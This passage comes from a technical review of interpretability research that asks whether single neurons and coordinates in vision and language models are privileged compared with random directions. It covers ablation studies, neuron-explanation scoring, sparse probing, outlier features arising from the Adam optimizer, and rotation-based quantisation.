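Overall accuracy can also obscure what a unit does. Suppose a test set has 1,000 classes with 50 images each, and the network labels every image of one class correctly. If removing a unit makes the network mislabel all 50 of those images and changes no other labels, overall accuracy falls by only 50/50,000, or 0.1 percentage points, although the network can no longer recognise that class. Removing another unit might lower accuracy by the same amount by causing one more error in each of 50 classes, but only the first unit has a separable role.

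*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018) therefore measured the loss in accuracy for each class separately, in AlexNet and ResNet18 networks trained on ImageNet and Places365. Unit 115 at conv5 of the Places365 AlexNet responds to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points for youth hostels and 15 points for bedrooms. A drop of 0.2 points over 365 classes adds up to 73 points, so these two classes account for about half of the net loss. Removing a unit that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. For more than half of the conv5 units, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points, but removing any one unit lowered overall accuracy by less than 1%.

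Zhou and colleagues confirmed that removing a more selective unit lowers overall accuracy less, but found that it lowers accuracy more on the class it affects most. This largely reconciles the two papers.

The loss in the worst-hit class should be compared with what chance would produce, because it is the largest among several hundred classes. Suppose removing a unit turned 3% of answers from right to wrong and another 3% from wrong to right, at random. With 200 test images per class, as in Places365, the worst of the 365 classes would lose about 5 points. With 50 images per class, as in ImageNet, the worst of the 1,000 classes would lose about 11. Chance can't explain a 50-point loss for waterfalls after removing a unit that responds to waterfalls, but it could explain some of the smaller losses.

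Zhou and colleagues also trained an AlexNet with dropout on the channels of conv5, where AlexNet normally has none. Removing a single conv5 unit then did much less damage to the worst-hit class. The number of conv5 units that Network Dissection found interpretable also fell sharply, so the features had probably spread over many units, as Bereska and Gavves suggested. If the network had instead kept spare copies of its detectors, those copies would still have matched concepts. At conv4, which had no dropout, removing a single unit did more damage to the worst-hit class than before.

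### Removing sets of units

A network can still work after losing one unit because other units carry the same information. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, therefore removed sets of the 512 units in conv5_3, the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 trained on Places365. For each scene class, they ranked the units by how much removing each one reduced accuracy on that class in the training images. They then removed sets of units and measured the effect on held-out images.

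The four most important units for ski resorts detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. The table shows how well the network told ski resorts from other scenes after each removal, and how well it chose among all 365 classes:

| Units removed | Ski resort or not (chance 50%) | All classes (chance 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important | 64.0% | not given |
| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
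| 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The pattern held across classes. Removing the 20 most important units for a class reduced accuracy on that class to 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 instead reduced it by only 3.6 percentage points.

Bau and colleagues did not repeat this with rotated axes, by removing the 20 most important of those for each class. A rough calculation suggests that doing so would harm classification less. If the later layers detected a class along one direction, random relative to the axes, the 20 largest of its 512 weights would account for only about 23% of its squared length, so removing those 20 axes would leave most of the signal. But VGG-16 has further non-linear layers after conv5_3, so this is only a hint that the classes line up with the units.

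They also studied a generative adversarial network, which had learned from photographs of churches to generate similar images. At layer4, an intermediate layer with 512 units, they removed the 20 units that best matched trees. Across 10,000 generated images, the area covered by trees fell by 53.3%. The buildings stayed, and the network filled in the walls and windows that the trees had hidden. Switching on 20 door units added doors in plausible places, such as on a building, but almost never in the sky or on a tree.

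These units clearly and selectively affect what the network draws. Nearly half the tree area remained, which suggests that other units also contribute to trees. This experiment didn't compare the units with random directions either, so it can't show that they control trees better than other axes of the same layer would.

### Training networks to be less selective

Leavitt and Morcos describe another limitation of ablation. It removes a unit from a network that learned to work with that unit in place, so it can't show whether the network needed to learn selective units at all. To test this, they added the units' average selectivity to the training objective, which let them lower or raise it. They trained 20 copies of each network at each setting.

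| Network and dataset | Average selectivity | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | from 0.35 to 0.22 | from 51.57% to 53.60% |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | from 0.35 to 0.12 | no significant change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | about 2.5 times lower | no change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | about 20 times lower | about 2 points lower |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 5 times lower | 0.5 points lower |
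| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 10 times lower | about 1 point lower |

Pushing selectivity up hurt accuracy at every strength they tried, and at a high setting ResNet18 fell to about 25%.

A network could satisfy the penalty by rotating its selective directions off the axes, which would leave the information intact. Leavitt and Morcos checked for this by searching each layer for the weighted combinations of units with the highest selectivity. Overall, these combinations also became less selective as the penalty grew, so the networks had not just moved their selectivity off the axes. In the last two convolutional layers, however, the maximum stayed about the same at every penalty setting, so class selectivity there may well have moved off the axes with little loss of accuracy. If so, training can produce something like the 2013 finding close to the output, though ordinary networks are not trained with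 this penalty.

The results show that image classifiers can do without most of their class-selective units. The units may still be more than arbitrary axes, since a unit with low class selectivity could detect an edge or texture that many classes share.

Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, found that class selectivity in ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet rose sharply in the first epoch (one pass through the training data), then fell back in all but the last of the network's four modules. A strong penalty on selectivity in the first three modules hurt accuracy if it applied from the start, but did little harm if it began after the first epoch. In the first three modules of the fully trained networks, removing the most selective channels first did less damage than removing channels in random order, but in the last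 module it did more. Ranadive and colleagues think the selective channels in earlier layers are left over from a crude early solution. They compared selective channels only with randomly chosen channels, so their results don't show how selective channels compare with random mixtures of channels.

### A fair causal test

In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) complain that claims about single neurons often rest on intuition and striking pictures, and they ask for hypotheses that an experiment could refute. For example, if networks rely on single neurons that detect curves, removing those neurons should hurt accuracy on round objects in proportion to how selective they are for curves. Removing a curve-selective direction that doesn't align with any single neuron should hurt accuracy more than removing single neurons if networks rely more on combinations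 of neurons.

That experiment would show whether units are the best directions for a feature. To show that they are privileged, one has to compare them with random directions. For a direction v of length 1 and an average activation vector μ, one can remove v by holding the value along it at its mean:

φ′(x) = φ(x) − ⟨φ(x) − μ, v⟩ v.

The average squared change this makes to the activations is the variance of the layer's values along v. The comparison is fair only if the unit and the random direction have the same variance. Suppose ten units in a layer of 100 have a variance of 9.1 and the other ninety have a variance of 0.1, with no correlations between them. A random direction typically has a variance of about 1, the average across the layer's units. Removing one of the ten high-variance units therefore causes an average squared change about nine times as large as removing a typical random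 direction, and may do more damage for that reason alone.

One remedy is to rotate only among units with similar variances. Another is to add noise of a fixed size along a single unit or a random direction, although this measures how sensitive the later layers are to the direction, not how much they use its normal values. The replacement value also matters. Morcos and colleagues found that setting channels to zero did less damage than setting them to their mean, perhaps because a ReLU unit outputs zero when it detects nothing. Zero has no such meaning along a random direction, so a careful test would try both zero and the mean.

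Zhou and colleagues came closest to such a test. To remove a random direction, they rotated a layer's activations at random, set one rotated coordinate to zero, and rotated back. Removing single units did more damage to the worst-hit class than removing random directions, both at conv5 of AlexNet and at layer4 of ResNet18. The chance losses described above should affect units and random directions alike, so they are unlikely to explain the whole gap. Removing units also lowered overall accuracy more, but the difference was tiny.

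The ResNet18 result is especially relevant to the 2013 claim because the channels of layer4 are in effect the penultimate units, with only an average over the grid between them and the output layer. Units near the output can apparently have a more specific causal role than random directions, even if their top images look no more coherent. However, Zhou and colleagues don't mention matching the variances, so part of the gap may come from a few units with unusually large variance.

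*Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) reports that removing single units from a language model with an unusual feed-forward layer hardly changed its predictions. Removing the direction that separates function words from content words did 148 times as much damage as removing a random direction of equal length. But even at equal length, activations probably vary much more along a direction chosen because it carries a feature than along a random one. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) accounted for a grammatical behaviour with about 100 times fewer neurons than coordinates of the feed-forward layer's output, where no activation function acts.

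Nobody seems to have compared removing single units with removing random directions of matched variance at every layer. The largest gap in the evidence is in the early convolutional layers, where no study discussed here has made the comparison at all, even though separately trained networks have the most similar units there.

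## Neurons inside the feed-forward layers of language models

In a language model's feed-forward layers, as in AlexNet's hidden layers, an activation function acts on each neuron separately. But the input is text, so researchers can't score the neurons with Network Dissection's outlined objects and have used written explanations and labelled text instead.

### Which numbers count as neurons

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Each block of a transformer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, also called a multilayer perceptron or MLP, which handles each token on its own. Leaving attention aside, the feed-forward part changes a token's residual stream h to

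h′ = h + W_out σ(W_in γ(h) + b_in) + b_out.

Here γ normalises h, W_in expands it into a wider hidden layer, σ is the activation function, and W_out turns the result back into a vector the size of h. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) studied Pythia, a family of open models. In the largest version it studied, h has 4,096 coordinates and the hidden layer has 16,384 neurons.

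A neuron here is one entry of the vector a = σ(W_in γ(h) + b_in), where σ is the activation function. As at fc6, the next weight matrix can undo a rotation applied to a, but not one applied before σ, so the neurons form a privileged basis.

### Scoring a neuron by its explanation

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used one language model to explain the neurons of another. The procedure has three steps:

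1. GPT-4 receives passages on which the neuron is highly active, as a list of tokens with the neuron's activation beside each one, and writes a short explanation of what the neuron responds to.
2. GPT-4 receives the explanation and some text without the activations, and estimates the activation on every token.
3. The score is the correlation between the estimated and the real activations.

As a made-up example, suppose a neuron responds to Canada, and GPT-4 has to simulate it from one of two explanations:

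| Token | Real activation | Simulated from "references to Canada" | Simulated from "nationalities" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Canadian | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| team | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| visited | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Toronto | 6 | 10 | 0 |
| today | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first explanation scores 0.98 and the second 0.76. The procedure doesn't require *a* to be a single neuron, so it can score any direction in the layer.

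The team applied it to all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, the largest version of OpenAI's 2019 model. According to OpenAI's summary, the vast majority of the explanations scored poorly. Just over 1,000 neurons, about 0.3 per cent, had explanations scoring at least 0.8, and most of those neurons were not very interesting.

A neuron can score low because it has no simple description, or because GPT-4 failed to find one or to simulate the neuron. Scores rose when GPT-4 revised its explanations using counterexamples and when a more capable model wrote them, and people still wrote better explanations than GPT-4 did, so the absolute scores are a poor guide to how many neurons are meaningful. Scores also improved when the team trained models with different activation functions, which suggests that the activation function affects how interpretable neurons become.

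### Neurons, random directions and fitted directions

Comparing neurons with random directions is more informative than looking at absolute scores, because GPT-4's failings affect the scores of both. Bills and colleagues made this comparison at layer 10 of GPT-2 small, the second to last of its 12 layers (numbered from 0). They also searched for directions that are easy to explain. Starting from a random direction, they had GPT-4 explain it, adjusted the direction so that its real values correlated better with the simulated ones, and repeated the two steps.

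| Direction | Average score |
|---|---|
| Random directions | about 0.06 |
| Single neurons | about 0.15 |
| Directions optimised for explainability | about 0.72 |

Unlike the vision experiments, this one scored all three kinds of direction on the same layer, and their ranking matched the order the vision results had suggested. The neurons scored higher than random directions, even close to the output, but their lead was small in absolute terms. A correlation of 0.15 explains only about 2% of the variance in the activations, and one of 0.06 explains about 0.4%.

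Some of the neurons' lead over random directions may come from how their activations are distributed. The hidden layer has 3,072 neurons, so a random direction gives each a weight of about 1/55. If the neurons were uncorrelated and had equal variance, even a perfect simulation of one neuron would correlate with the random direction at only about 0.02. Because a random direction adds up thousands of small contributions, it will also tend to take middling values on most tokens, whereas a short explanation mostly predicts whether something is present.

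The score of 0.72 is harder to interpret. A weighted sum of a layer's activations can recover many properties of text, so a search over 3,072 weights should find a direction that tracks one of them. Such a direction is easy to explain, but the later layers may not use it. Sparse autoencoders instead learn a large set of directions that can rebuild the activations.

### Scores that reward vague explanations

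Bills and colleagues computed these scores on a mix of passages that strongly activate the neuron and passages drawn at random. This "top-and-random" sampling saves effort, because few passages in a purely random sample would activate a rarely active neuron. But it also gives the strongest activations far more weight than they have in ordinary text.

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, devised two tests for such scores. Both start with an explanation that fits a neuron and a list of the inputs that the explanation covers. The missing labels test deletes about half of the inputs from the list, which makes the explanation too narrow. The extra labels test adds random inputs to about double the list's length, which makes the explanation too broad. A sound score should fall in both tests.

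They ran the checks on neurons and other units in vision and language models. The table gives the average share of units whose score fell by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Score | Half the labels removed | Labels doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the top inputs that fit the explanation | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| Intersection over union | 93.6% | 99.8% |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% |
| Correlation over a uniform sample | 99.4% | 99.9% |
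| Correlation over a top-and-random sample | 87.8% | 60.3% |

Oikarinen and colleagues required at least 90% on every test, and their top-and-random version, which used 25 inputs from the top 0.2% and 25 random ones, failed. Suppose a neuron is active on exactly 0.2% of inputs, and an explanation covers those inputs plus another 0.2% on which the neuron is inactive. The correlation over all inputs is about 0.71. But only about 5% of samples include any of the wrongly covered inputs among the 25 random ones, and the explanation gets a perfect score on the rest.

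Bills and colleagues scored every token in a passage, so an explanation also had to identify the right tokens within each passage. Their score is therefore stricter than the example, but the bias remains. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested the GPT-2 XL explanations against a tougher standard, which requires a neuron to activate on all the text that fits its explanation and on no other text. It reports high error rates even for the explanations with the most confident scores. Interventions on the neurons also gave little or no evidence that they play the causal role the explanations imply.

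A neuron's strongest activations may not matter most. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) reports that in vision models, a neuron's effect on the output is spread quite evenly over all inputs, including those that activate it only moderately.

The checks also apply to the earlier vision experiments. Szegedy and colleagues judged a unit by its top images, which is similar to using the measure in the first row of the table. That measure can't detect an explanation that is too broad. Network Dissection uses intersection over union, which passes both checks.

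Using top-and-random scores weakens the comparison at layer 10, but it still has some value because the same bias applied to neurons and random directions. Repeating the comparison with uniformly sampled text would show whether the gap depends on the sampling.

### How many neurons a feature needs

Gurnee and colleagues used labelled features of the text, such as whether a passage is in French, instead of written explanations. They trained classifiers called probes to detect each feature from a layer's neurons. A k-sparse probe gives a non-zero weight to at most k neurons. If a probe with k = 1 detects a feature well, a single neuron tracks that feature. If accuracy improves a lot at k = 3, the feature probably involves several neurons.

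Choosing the neurons is the hard part because a layer of 16,384 neurons has about 134 million pairs and more than 700 billion triples. Gurnee and colleagues first kept the neurons whose average activation differed most between text with and without the feature. For small k, they used an algorithm that can find a provably optimal subset of these. For larger k, they trained a probe on many neurons, dropped those with the smallest weights, and repeated this until k remained.

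They scored the probes with F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

A probe therefore can't score well by detecting only a few clear cases or by responding to everything. The study covered more than 100 features in seven Pythia models ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

"Finding Neurons in a Haystack" looked in the early layers for neurons that detect compounds such as "social security", whose meaning differs from that of their parts. The probes had to distinguish each compound from other word pairs that contain one of its words, such as "social" or "security". Many single neurons did this almost perfectly, but on a wider range of text the same neurons responded to many unrelated phrases.

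Several such neurons can still identify one phrase together. Suppose there are a million possible word pairs, and each of three neurons responds to "social security" and to a random 1% of the others. All three would respond to only about one other pair, so a high sum of their activations would nearly always mean "social security". Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in one layer whose summed activations separated the phrase almost perfectly from every other word pair they observed.

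Word pairs suit this arrangement because only one pair can end at a given token, so two pairs never use the same neurons at once. The weights offer some indirect evidence for the arrangement. A neuron can detect a pair by computing ReLU(x + y − 1), where x and y are 1 if the first and second words are present and 0 otherwise. The negative constant keeps the output at zero unless both words are present. In the first quarter of the layers, neurons tended to combine large input weights with large negative constants, as the researchers' idealised model of superposition predicts.

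In the middle layers, single neurons often seemed to be enough to identify a kind of text. Some were active almost only in one kind, such as French text, code in the programming language Go, or US patent documents. One neuron in the 1-billion-parameter model responded to the word "return", which many programming languages use, only when the code was in Go.

Gurnee and colleagues also set some of these neurons to zero. In the smallest model, removing the French neuron raised the prediction error on French text by 8% on average and barely affected other text. In the largest model, removing one neuron raised the error on French text by only 0.2%. This is good evidence that the French neuron has a separable role in the small model, but the researchers didn't remove random directions for comparison.

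Sparse probes did poorly, however, at detecting whether a factual statement was false. Accuracy kept improving until the probe used about 1,024 neurons, when it reached 90% in the best layer. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that the probe picked up a general pattern of surprise instead of a feature for falsehood.

### Why early neurons can get high scores

The results of Gurnee and Bills seem to conflict on how interpretability changes with depth. Gurnee and colleagues found the most polysemantic neurons in the early layers and the cleanest ones in the middle. Bills and colleagues at OpenAI suggest that later layers may be harder to explain. *Automated Interpretability*, a set of class notes by Atkinson and Feucht (2024), likewise reports that neurons' explanation scores are low and fall with depth.

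The two scores measure different things. An early neuron often depends on only a token or two, which makes it easy to simulate, and its strongest activations may share a theme that its weaker ones don't. A neuron in layer 1 of the smallest Pythia model responds to "prime factors" and many unrelated phrases. But when Gurnee and colleagues ran it on 10 billion tokens, 16 of its 20 strongest activations were on the same part of German words beginning with "Schönhe". An explanation based on those examples could score well on similar passages and miss nearly everything else the neuron does.

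Late neurons may score poorly because GPT-4 explained each neuron by the text that activates it, while some neurons are easier to understand by their effect on the next token. For example, Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that activate on the punctuation at the end of a sentence and make most capitalised tokens more likely. Lower explanation scores in later layers therefore don't show that late neurons are closer to arbitrary axes. Testing that would also require scoring random directions at every depth.

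Probing can also misidentify what a neuron responds to. One neuron found by probing for ice hockey players actually responded to words connected with Canada. Another seemed to detect the titles of scientific papers, with an F1 above 0.95, but in ordinary text less than half of its activations were on titles, and most of the rest were on section headings.

A probe may also need several neurons to detect a feature even when each neuron has a single clear meaning. A model might represent "living female soccer player" with one neuron for being alive, one for being female and one for soccer, so detecting the feature would require a 3-sparse probe.

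### The same probes on random axes

Gurnee and colleagues directly compared neurons with random directions for compound words. They multiplied the layer's activations by a square matrix of normally distributed random numbers, so that each new axis was a random mixture of all the neurons. They trained a one-axis probe on each of the 100 axes whose values differed most between positive and negative examples, and kept the 50 best. They did the same for the original neurons, and averaged the results for the random directions over five matrices.

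The neurons predicted the compound words better than the random axes did. Usually one to five neurons stood out, and many others still predicted well. Probes with larger k also generally had lower error on the original neurons. Both sets of 50 were the best of equally many candidates, so selecting the best afterwards doesn't favour the neurons.

This complements the test at layer 10, because models handle compound words mainly in early layers. It also shows that polysemantic neurons can be privileged in a real model. Gurnee and colleagues think the test understates the difference, since telling "social security" from other pairs that contain one of its words is much easier than telling it from all other phrases. They didn't repeat the test for French or Go code, where the gap would probably be larger.

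### Recurrence and other sets of axes

Few of these neurons recur when the model is trained again. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* compared models trained from five different random seeds by correlating every pair of neurons over 100 million tokens. Only 1–5% of neurons matched well enough across the models to pass a threshold set against random baselines. These neurons usually had a clear interpretation and fell into a small number of families. But many neurons with a clear meaning may still lack a close counterpart in other models, as in Li's example of the six face filters.

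In the MIT thesis *Understanding Concept Representations and their Transformations in Transformer Models*, Kearney (2023) compared the neurons of GPT-2 medium with other sets of axes that earlier researchers had used. The neurons represented simple linguistic properties, such as whether a word is a plural noun or a past-tense verb, better than the other axes did. This supports the theoretical argument for neurons, though the comparison didn't include random directions.

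All these experiments used models that are now old and small. Gurnee and colleagues noted in 2023 that their largest model was already less than a tenth the size of the leading ones, although they expected the basic findings to carry over. There is more recent evidence that single neurons are special. In 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues needed far fewer neurons than output coordinates to account for a grammatical behaviour.

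## The residual stream, where no activation function acts on single coordinates

The activation function that gives feed-forward neurons their own axes doesn't act on individual coordinates of the residual stream. If units are special because of the activation function, these coordinates should look like random directions at every depth.

### Why the axes should be arbitrary

Leaving normalisation aside for a moment, each block changes the stream h to

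h′ = h + W_out F(W_in h),

where W_in reads from the stream, W_out writes to it, and F is everything the block does in between. Now rotate the stream by Q, and replace W_in with W_inQᵀ and W_out with QW_out. The block then produces

Qh + QW_out F(W_inQᵀQh) = Qh′,

which is the old result in rotated form. If every block gets the same treatment, along with the matrices that turn tokens into vectors and vectors into predictions, the model's output stays the same for every text. Unlike at fc6, the matrices that write the values can rotate as well as those that read them.

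Normalisation is the main exception. Many models apply RMSNorm to the input of each block, dividing the vector by the root mean square of its coordinates and multiplying each coordinate i by a learned gain αᵢ. The division treats all directions alike, but the gains scale individual coordinates. LayerNorm, an older version, also subtracts the average of the coordinates. This subtraction singles out the diagonal direction (1, 1, …, 1), but that direction favours no coordinate over another.

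Multiplying the gains into W_in removes them from a finished model, so they don't add to what it can compute. During training, however, each gain is an adjustable number that scales a single coordinate.

### One BERT coordinate, several apparent meanings

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2021) applied the 2013 procedure to coordinates of this kind. BERT, a language model from 2018, turns each token of a sentence into a vector. Bolukbasi and colleagues took the final-layer vector of a special token that opens every input. Researchers often use this vector as a summary of the whole sentence. Bolukbasi and colleagues call its 768 coordinates neurons, although no activation function acts on them individually.

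For each coordinate they studied, the researchers collected the sentences with the highest values and asked annotators what pattern, if any, the sentences shared. They did this separately for each of four datasets: Wikipedia, a collection of books, questions from the website Quora, and a set that pairs questions with sentences from Wikipedia. Annotators also judged the top sentences for random directions, as well as sentences drawn at random, a control that the 2013 experiment lacked.

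A coordinate could show different clear patterns in different datasets. On average, annotators found about 2.5 patterns per coordinate. Someone who looked at only one dataset would have given the coordinate a single simple meaning and seen no sign of a mistake. Random directions also showed different clear patterns in different datasets.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion to the geometry of BERT's vectors and to the fact that common datasets each cover only a small part of all possible sentences. Similar sentences lie close together, so the sentences at the far end of a dataset tend to resemble one another along any direction. Suppose that along some direction, Wikipedia's sentences about rivers average 2.0 and the rest of Wikipedia is lower, while the highest group in a set of novels is quarrels between couples, at 1.6. Annotators will see rivers in Wikipedia's top sentences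 and quarrels in the novels'. Pooling the datasets wouldn't help much, since the top sentences would then all be about rivers.

This resembles the explanation for coherent rows at fc7, except that the clusters there come from image classes. It also exposes a weakness of the 2013 figures. Szegedy and colleagues used one set of images per network, a limitation that better captions or more rows wouldn't have fixed. A direction that picks out white dogs in ImageNet might pick out something different in photographs of kitchens.

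The BERT study mainly concerns the final layer, with only informal checks of layers 2 and 7. Little in the architecture would make residual-stream coordinates differ from random directions, so finding the same illusion in both is weak evidence about conv5 or feed-forward neurons. Relying on a single dataset is a problem at any layer.

### Coordinates with extreme values

In trained language models, some coordinates of the residual stream have much larger values than the rest. If the axes were arbitrary, a strong feature would spread over all d coordinates, each receiving about 1/√d of its size. Tim Dettmers, who researches model efficiency, reported coordinates with values up to 20 times larger than those in any other. *QUIK* (2023) reports a difference of up to 100 times, with the same coordinates in a layer standing out on every dataset. So the dataset can change what a coordinate seems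 to mean without changing which coordinates are extreme.

In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage and colleagues looked for the cause. They trained a 200-million-parameter model with 1,280 coordinates in its residual stream and ran it on 131,072 tokens. In a typical layer, between 20 and 60 coordinates exceeded 6 in absolute value at least once.

A cut-off of 6 is arbitrary, so they also used kurtosis, a measure of how much of a distribution's spread comes from extreme values. For one token with coordinates h₁ to h_d and mean μ, it is

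κ = mean of (hᵢ − μ)⁴ / [mean of (hᵢ − μ)²]².

Numbers from a normal distribution have a kurtosis of 3 (some researchers subtract the 3 and report "excess kurtosis"). In an arbitrary basis, each feature points in a random direction, and the coordinates of a random direction behave like draws from a normal distribution. The coordinates of a sum of such features do too, so their expected kurtosis is 3.

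A single outlier can greatly increase the kurtosis. If 1,279 coordinates have a standard normal distribution and the last has the value 20, the kurtosis is about 74. After a random rotation, the outlier contributes only about 20/√1,280 ≈ 0.56 to a typical coordinate, and the kurtosis returns to roughly 3. Elhage and colleagues found that kurtosis in their model was far above 3 on the original axes and almost exactly 3 after a random rotation.

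A kurtosis well above 3 implies a privileged basis, but a kurtosis of 3 doesn't rule one out, because features that line up with the coordinates could have normally distributed values themselves. The highest possible kurtosis is roughly d, the model's width, so comparisons between models of different widths are unreliable.

### Training with rotated axes

Elhage and colleagues first replaced LayerNorm with a version of RMSNorm that has a single gain for the whole vector, so the normalization does not depend on the axes. The model performed as well as before, and its outliers were, if anything, slightly more extreme.

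They next considered rounding error as a possible cause. Computers store numbers with limited precision and lose some of it when adding large numbers to small ones, so a model might benefit from keeping large features in separate coordinates. If so, rotating a trained model should raise its loss. They rotated every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream, and the loss changed by much less than it does between training runs with different starting weights.

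They then trained models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the blocks. One model used the same rotation everywhere. Another used a different rotation for every read and write. Both learned as well as an ordinary model:

| Rotation during training | Kurtosis in the residual stream | Kurtosis along the blocks' own axes |
|---|---|---|
| None | far above 3 | the same axes |
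| One shared rotation | almost exactly 3 | about as high as in the ordinary model |
| A different one for each read and write | almost exactly 3 | slightly raised, mostly in early layers |

So the outliers follow the axes in which the model stores its weights, and large ones appear only when the blocks share those axes. The model can perform well without the outliers.

That points to Adam, the optimizer behind most language models. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) changes the weights in proportion to the gradient, the list of numbers that gives how the loss responds to each weight. Adam instead updates each weight according to

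θᵢ ← θᵢ − η mᵢ / (√vᵢ + ε),

where η is the learning rate, mᵢ and vᵢ are running averages of that weight's gradient and squared gradient, and ε is a small constant. On its first step, Adam moves every weight that has a gradient by about η. A gradient of (1, 0) therefore gives a step of length η, while a gradient of equal length along the diagonal, (0.71, 0.71), gives a step of length 1.41η. SGD's steps would be equally long.

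This example shows that Adam treats the axes differently from other directions, but it doesn't explain why a few coordinates become so large. Elhage and colleagues came to suspect Adam by ruling out other explanations, and they say they haven't proved it is responsible.

### Changing the optimizer

Diego Caples and Rob Neuhaus followed up in *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* by training the same 12-million-parameter model on simple children's stories, once with Adam and once with SGD with momentum, which uses a running average of the gradient. Excess kurtosis passed 100 with Adam and stayed near 0 with SGD, though SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss.

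SGD and Adam differ in other ways besides their treatment of the axes. To isolate the effect of that treatment, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, used an optimizer they call OrthoAdam. It rotates each gradient by a fixed random matrix, computes Adam's step in the rotated coordinates, and rotates the step back. The table shows some of their results for a GPT-2 model with 130 million parameters. Perplexity measures prediction error, so lower is better. The SGD runs were eight times as long as the others.

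| Optimizer | Normalisation gains | Perplexity | Average kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | one per coordinate | 26.6 | 230.4 |
| Adam | one in total | 26.6 | 140.0 |
| SGD with momentum | one in total | 25.3 | 5.0 |
| SGD without momentum | one in total | 33.4 | 3.2 |
| OrthoAdam | one in total | 26.8 | 3.0 |
| OrthoAdam | one per coordinate | 26.7 | 380.9 |

With a single gain, rotating Adam's axes removes the outliers and barely raises perplexity. In the last row, though, separate gains bring the outliers back even when the optimizer works along other axes, which suggests Adam isn't the only cause. Elhage's group found that removing those gains alone didn't eliminate the outliers, and Kaul's results show that changing Adam alone doesn't either.

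All the models in the table also use a modified attention mechanism. In ordinary attention, the weights a token gives to itself and earlier tokens must add up to 1, and much of that weight goes to the first token. Kaul and colleagues let the weights add up to less. When they trained a model of the same size for longer with ordinary attention, OrthoAdam lowered the kurtosis of later tokens from 141.5 to 20.2, but lowered the first token's only from 514.9 to 446.4. With both OrthoAdam and the modified attention, kurtosis was 7.3 for later tokens and 10.1 for the first. So Adam's axes account for most of the high kurtosis in later tokens, while the extreme values at the first token depend heavily on attention.

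Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) showed in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models* that larger models can avoid outliers too. They trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens using Muon, an optimizer that adjusts each weight matrix as a whole. They also used a single normalisation gain and an extra learned matrix that redistributes the token embeddings. Training took only 2% longer, and excess kurtosis was 0.04, compared with 1,818.56 in standard models. Because the recipe combines three changes, this comparison can't show how much each one contributed.

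The task or the data also matters. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) reports far lower kurtosis in vision transformers than in language models of similar size. This fits Kapoor and colleagues' finding that rotation had no detectable effect when they matched vision transformers.

### Rotating outliers away

Engineers care about outliers because they interfere with quantisation, which saves memory and time by storing numbers with fewer bits. Suppose a vector's values must be rounded to 15 evenly spaced levels, from −7 to 7 steps. If one coordinate is 20, each step must be about 2.9, and every value smaller than 1.4 in size becomes zero. In the earlier example of 1,279 normal values and one outlier, about 85% of the coordinates become zero. After a random rotation, the largest value is around 4, so a step of about 0.6 is enough.

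Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues (2024), in *QuaRot*, used a rotation of the residual stream to store the weights and activations of existing models in 4 bits. They first multiplied the normalisation gains into the neighbouring weights. RMSNorm then only divides the vector by its size, which a rotation doesn't change, so they could build the rotation into the weight matrices without altering the model's output. The quantised 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 kept 99% of the original's accuracy on tasks given without examples.

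The same method works differently in the feed-forward layers. Ashkboos and colleagues couldn't build the rotation into the weights before the activation function, so they had to compute it separately, after the activation function, every time the model runs.

Rotation doesn't solve the whole problem. *DFRot* (2024) found that at 4 bits, rotations built from Hadamard matrices, whose entries all have the same absolute value, worked better than fully random ones. The gap disappeared when the few tokens with extremely large activations kept their full precision. *OffQ* (2026) still describes 4-bit storage of weights and activations as unreliable, even with the best rotation methods.

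These methods show that a model can work without outlier coordinates, but it may still need the information in them. Rotation spreads that information over all the coordinates, and the next matrix recovers it. Setting an outlier coordinate to zero would be a different experiment because it would remove the information.

### Changing only the activation function

The optimizer can make axes special without an activation function. Bird (2025), in *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions*, tested the reverse, using small autoencoders with no other component that favours particular axes. One version applied the S-shaped function tanh to each coordinate. The other applied it to the vector's length and left its direction alone:

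f(x) = tanh(‖x‖) · x/‖x‖.

The two functions give the same output only when the input lies on an axis. Both turn (1.41, 0) into (0.89, 0). For (1, 1), which has the same length, the ordinary version gives (0.76, 0.76) and the other gives (0.63, 0.63). For inputs of equal length, the ordinary version's output is therefore longer on the diagonal than on an axis, while the other version's output is the same length in every direction.

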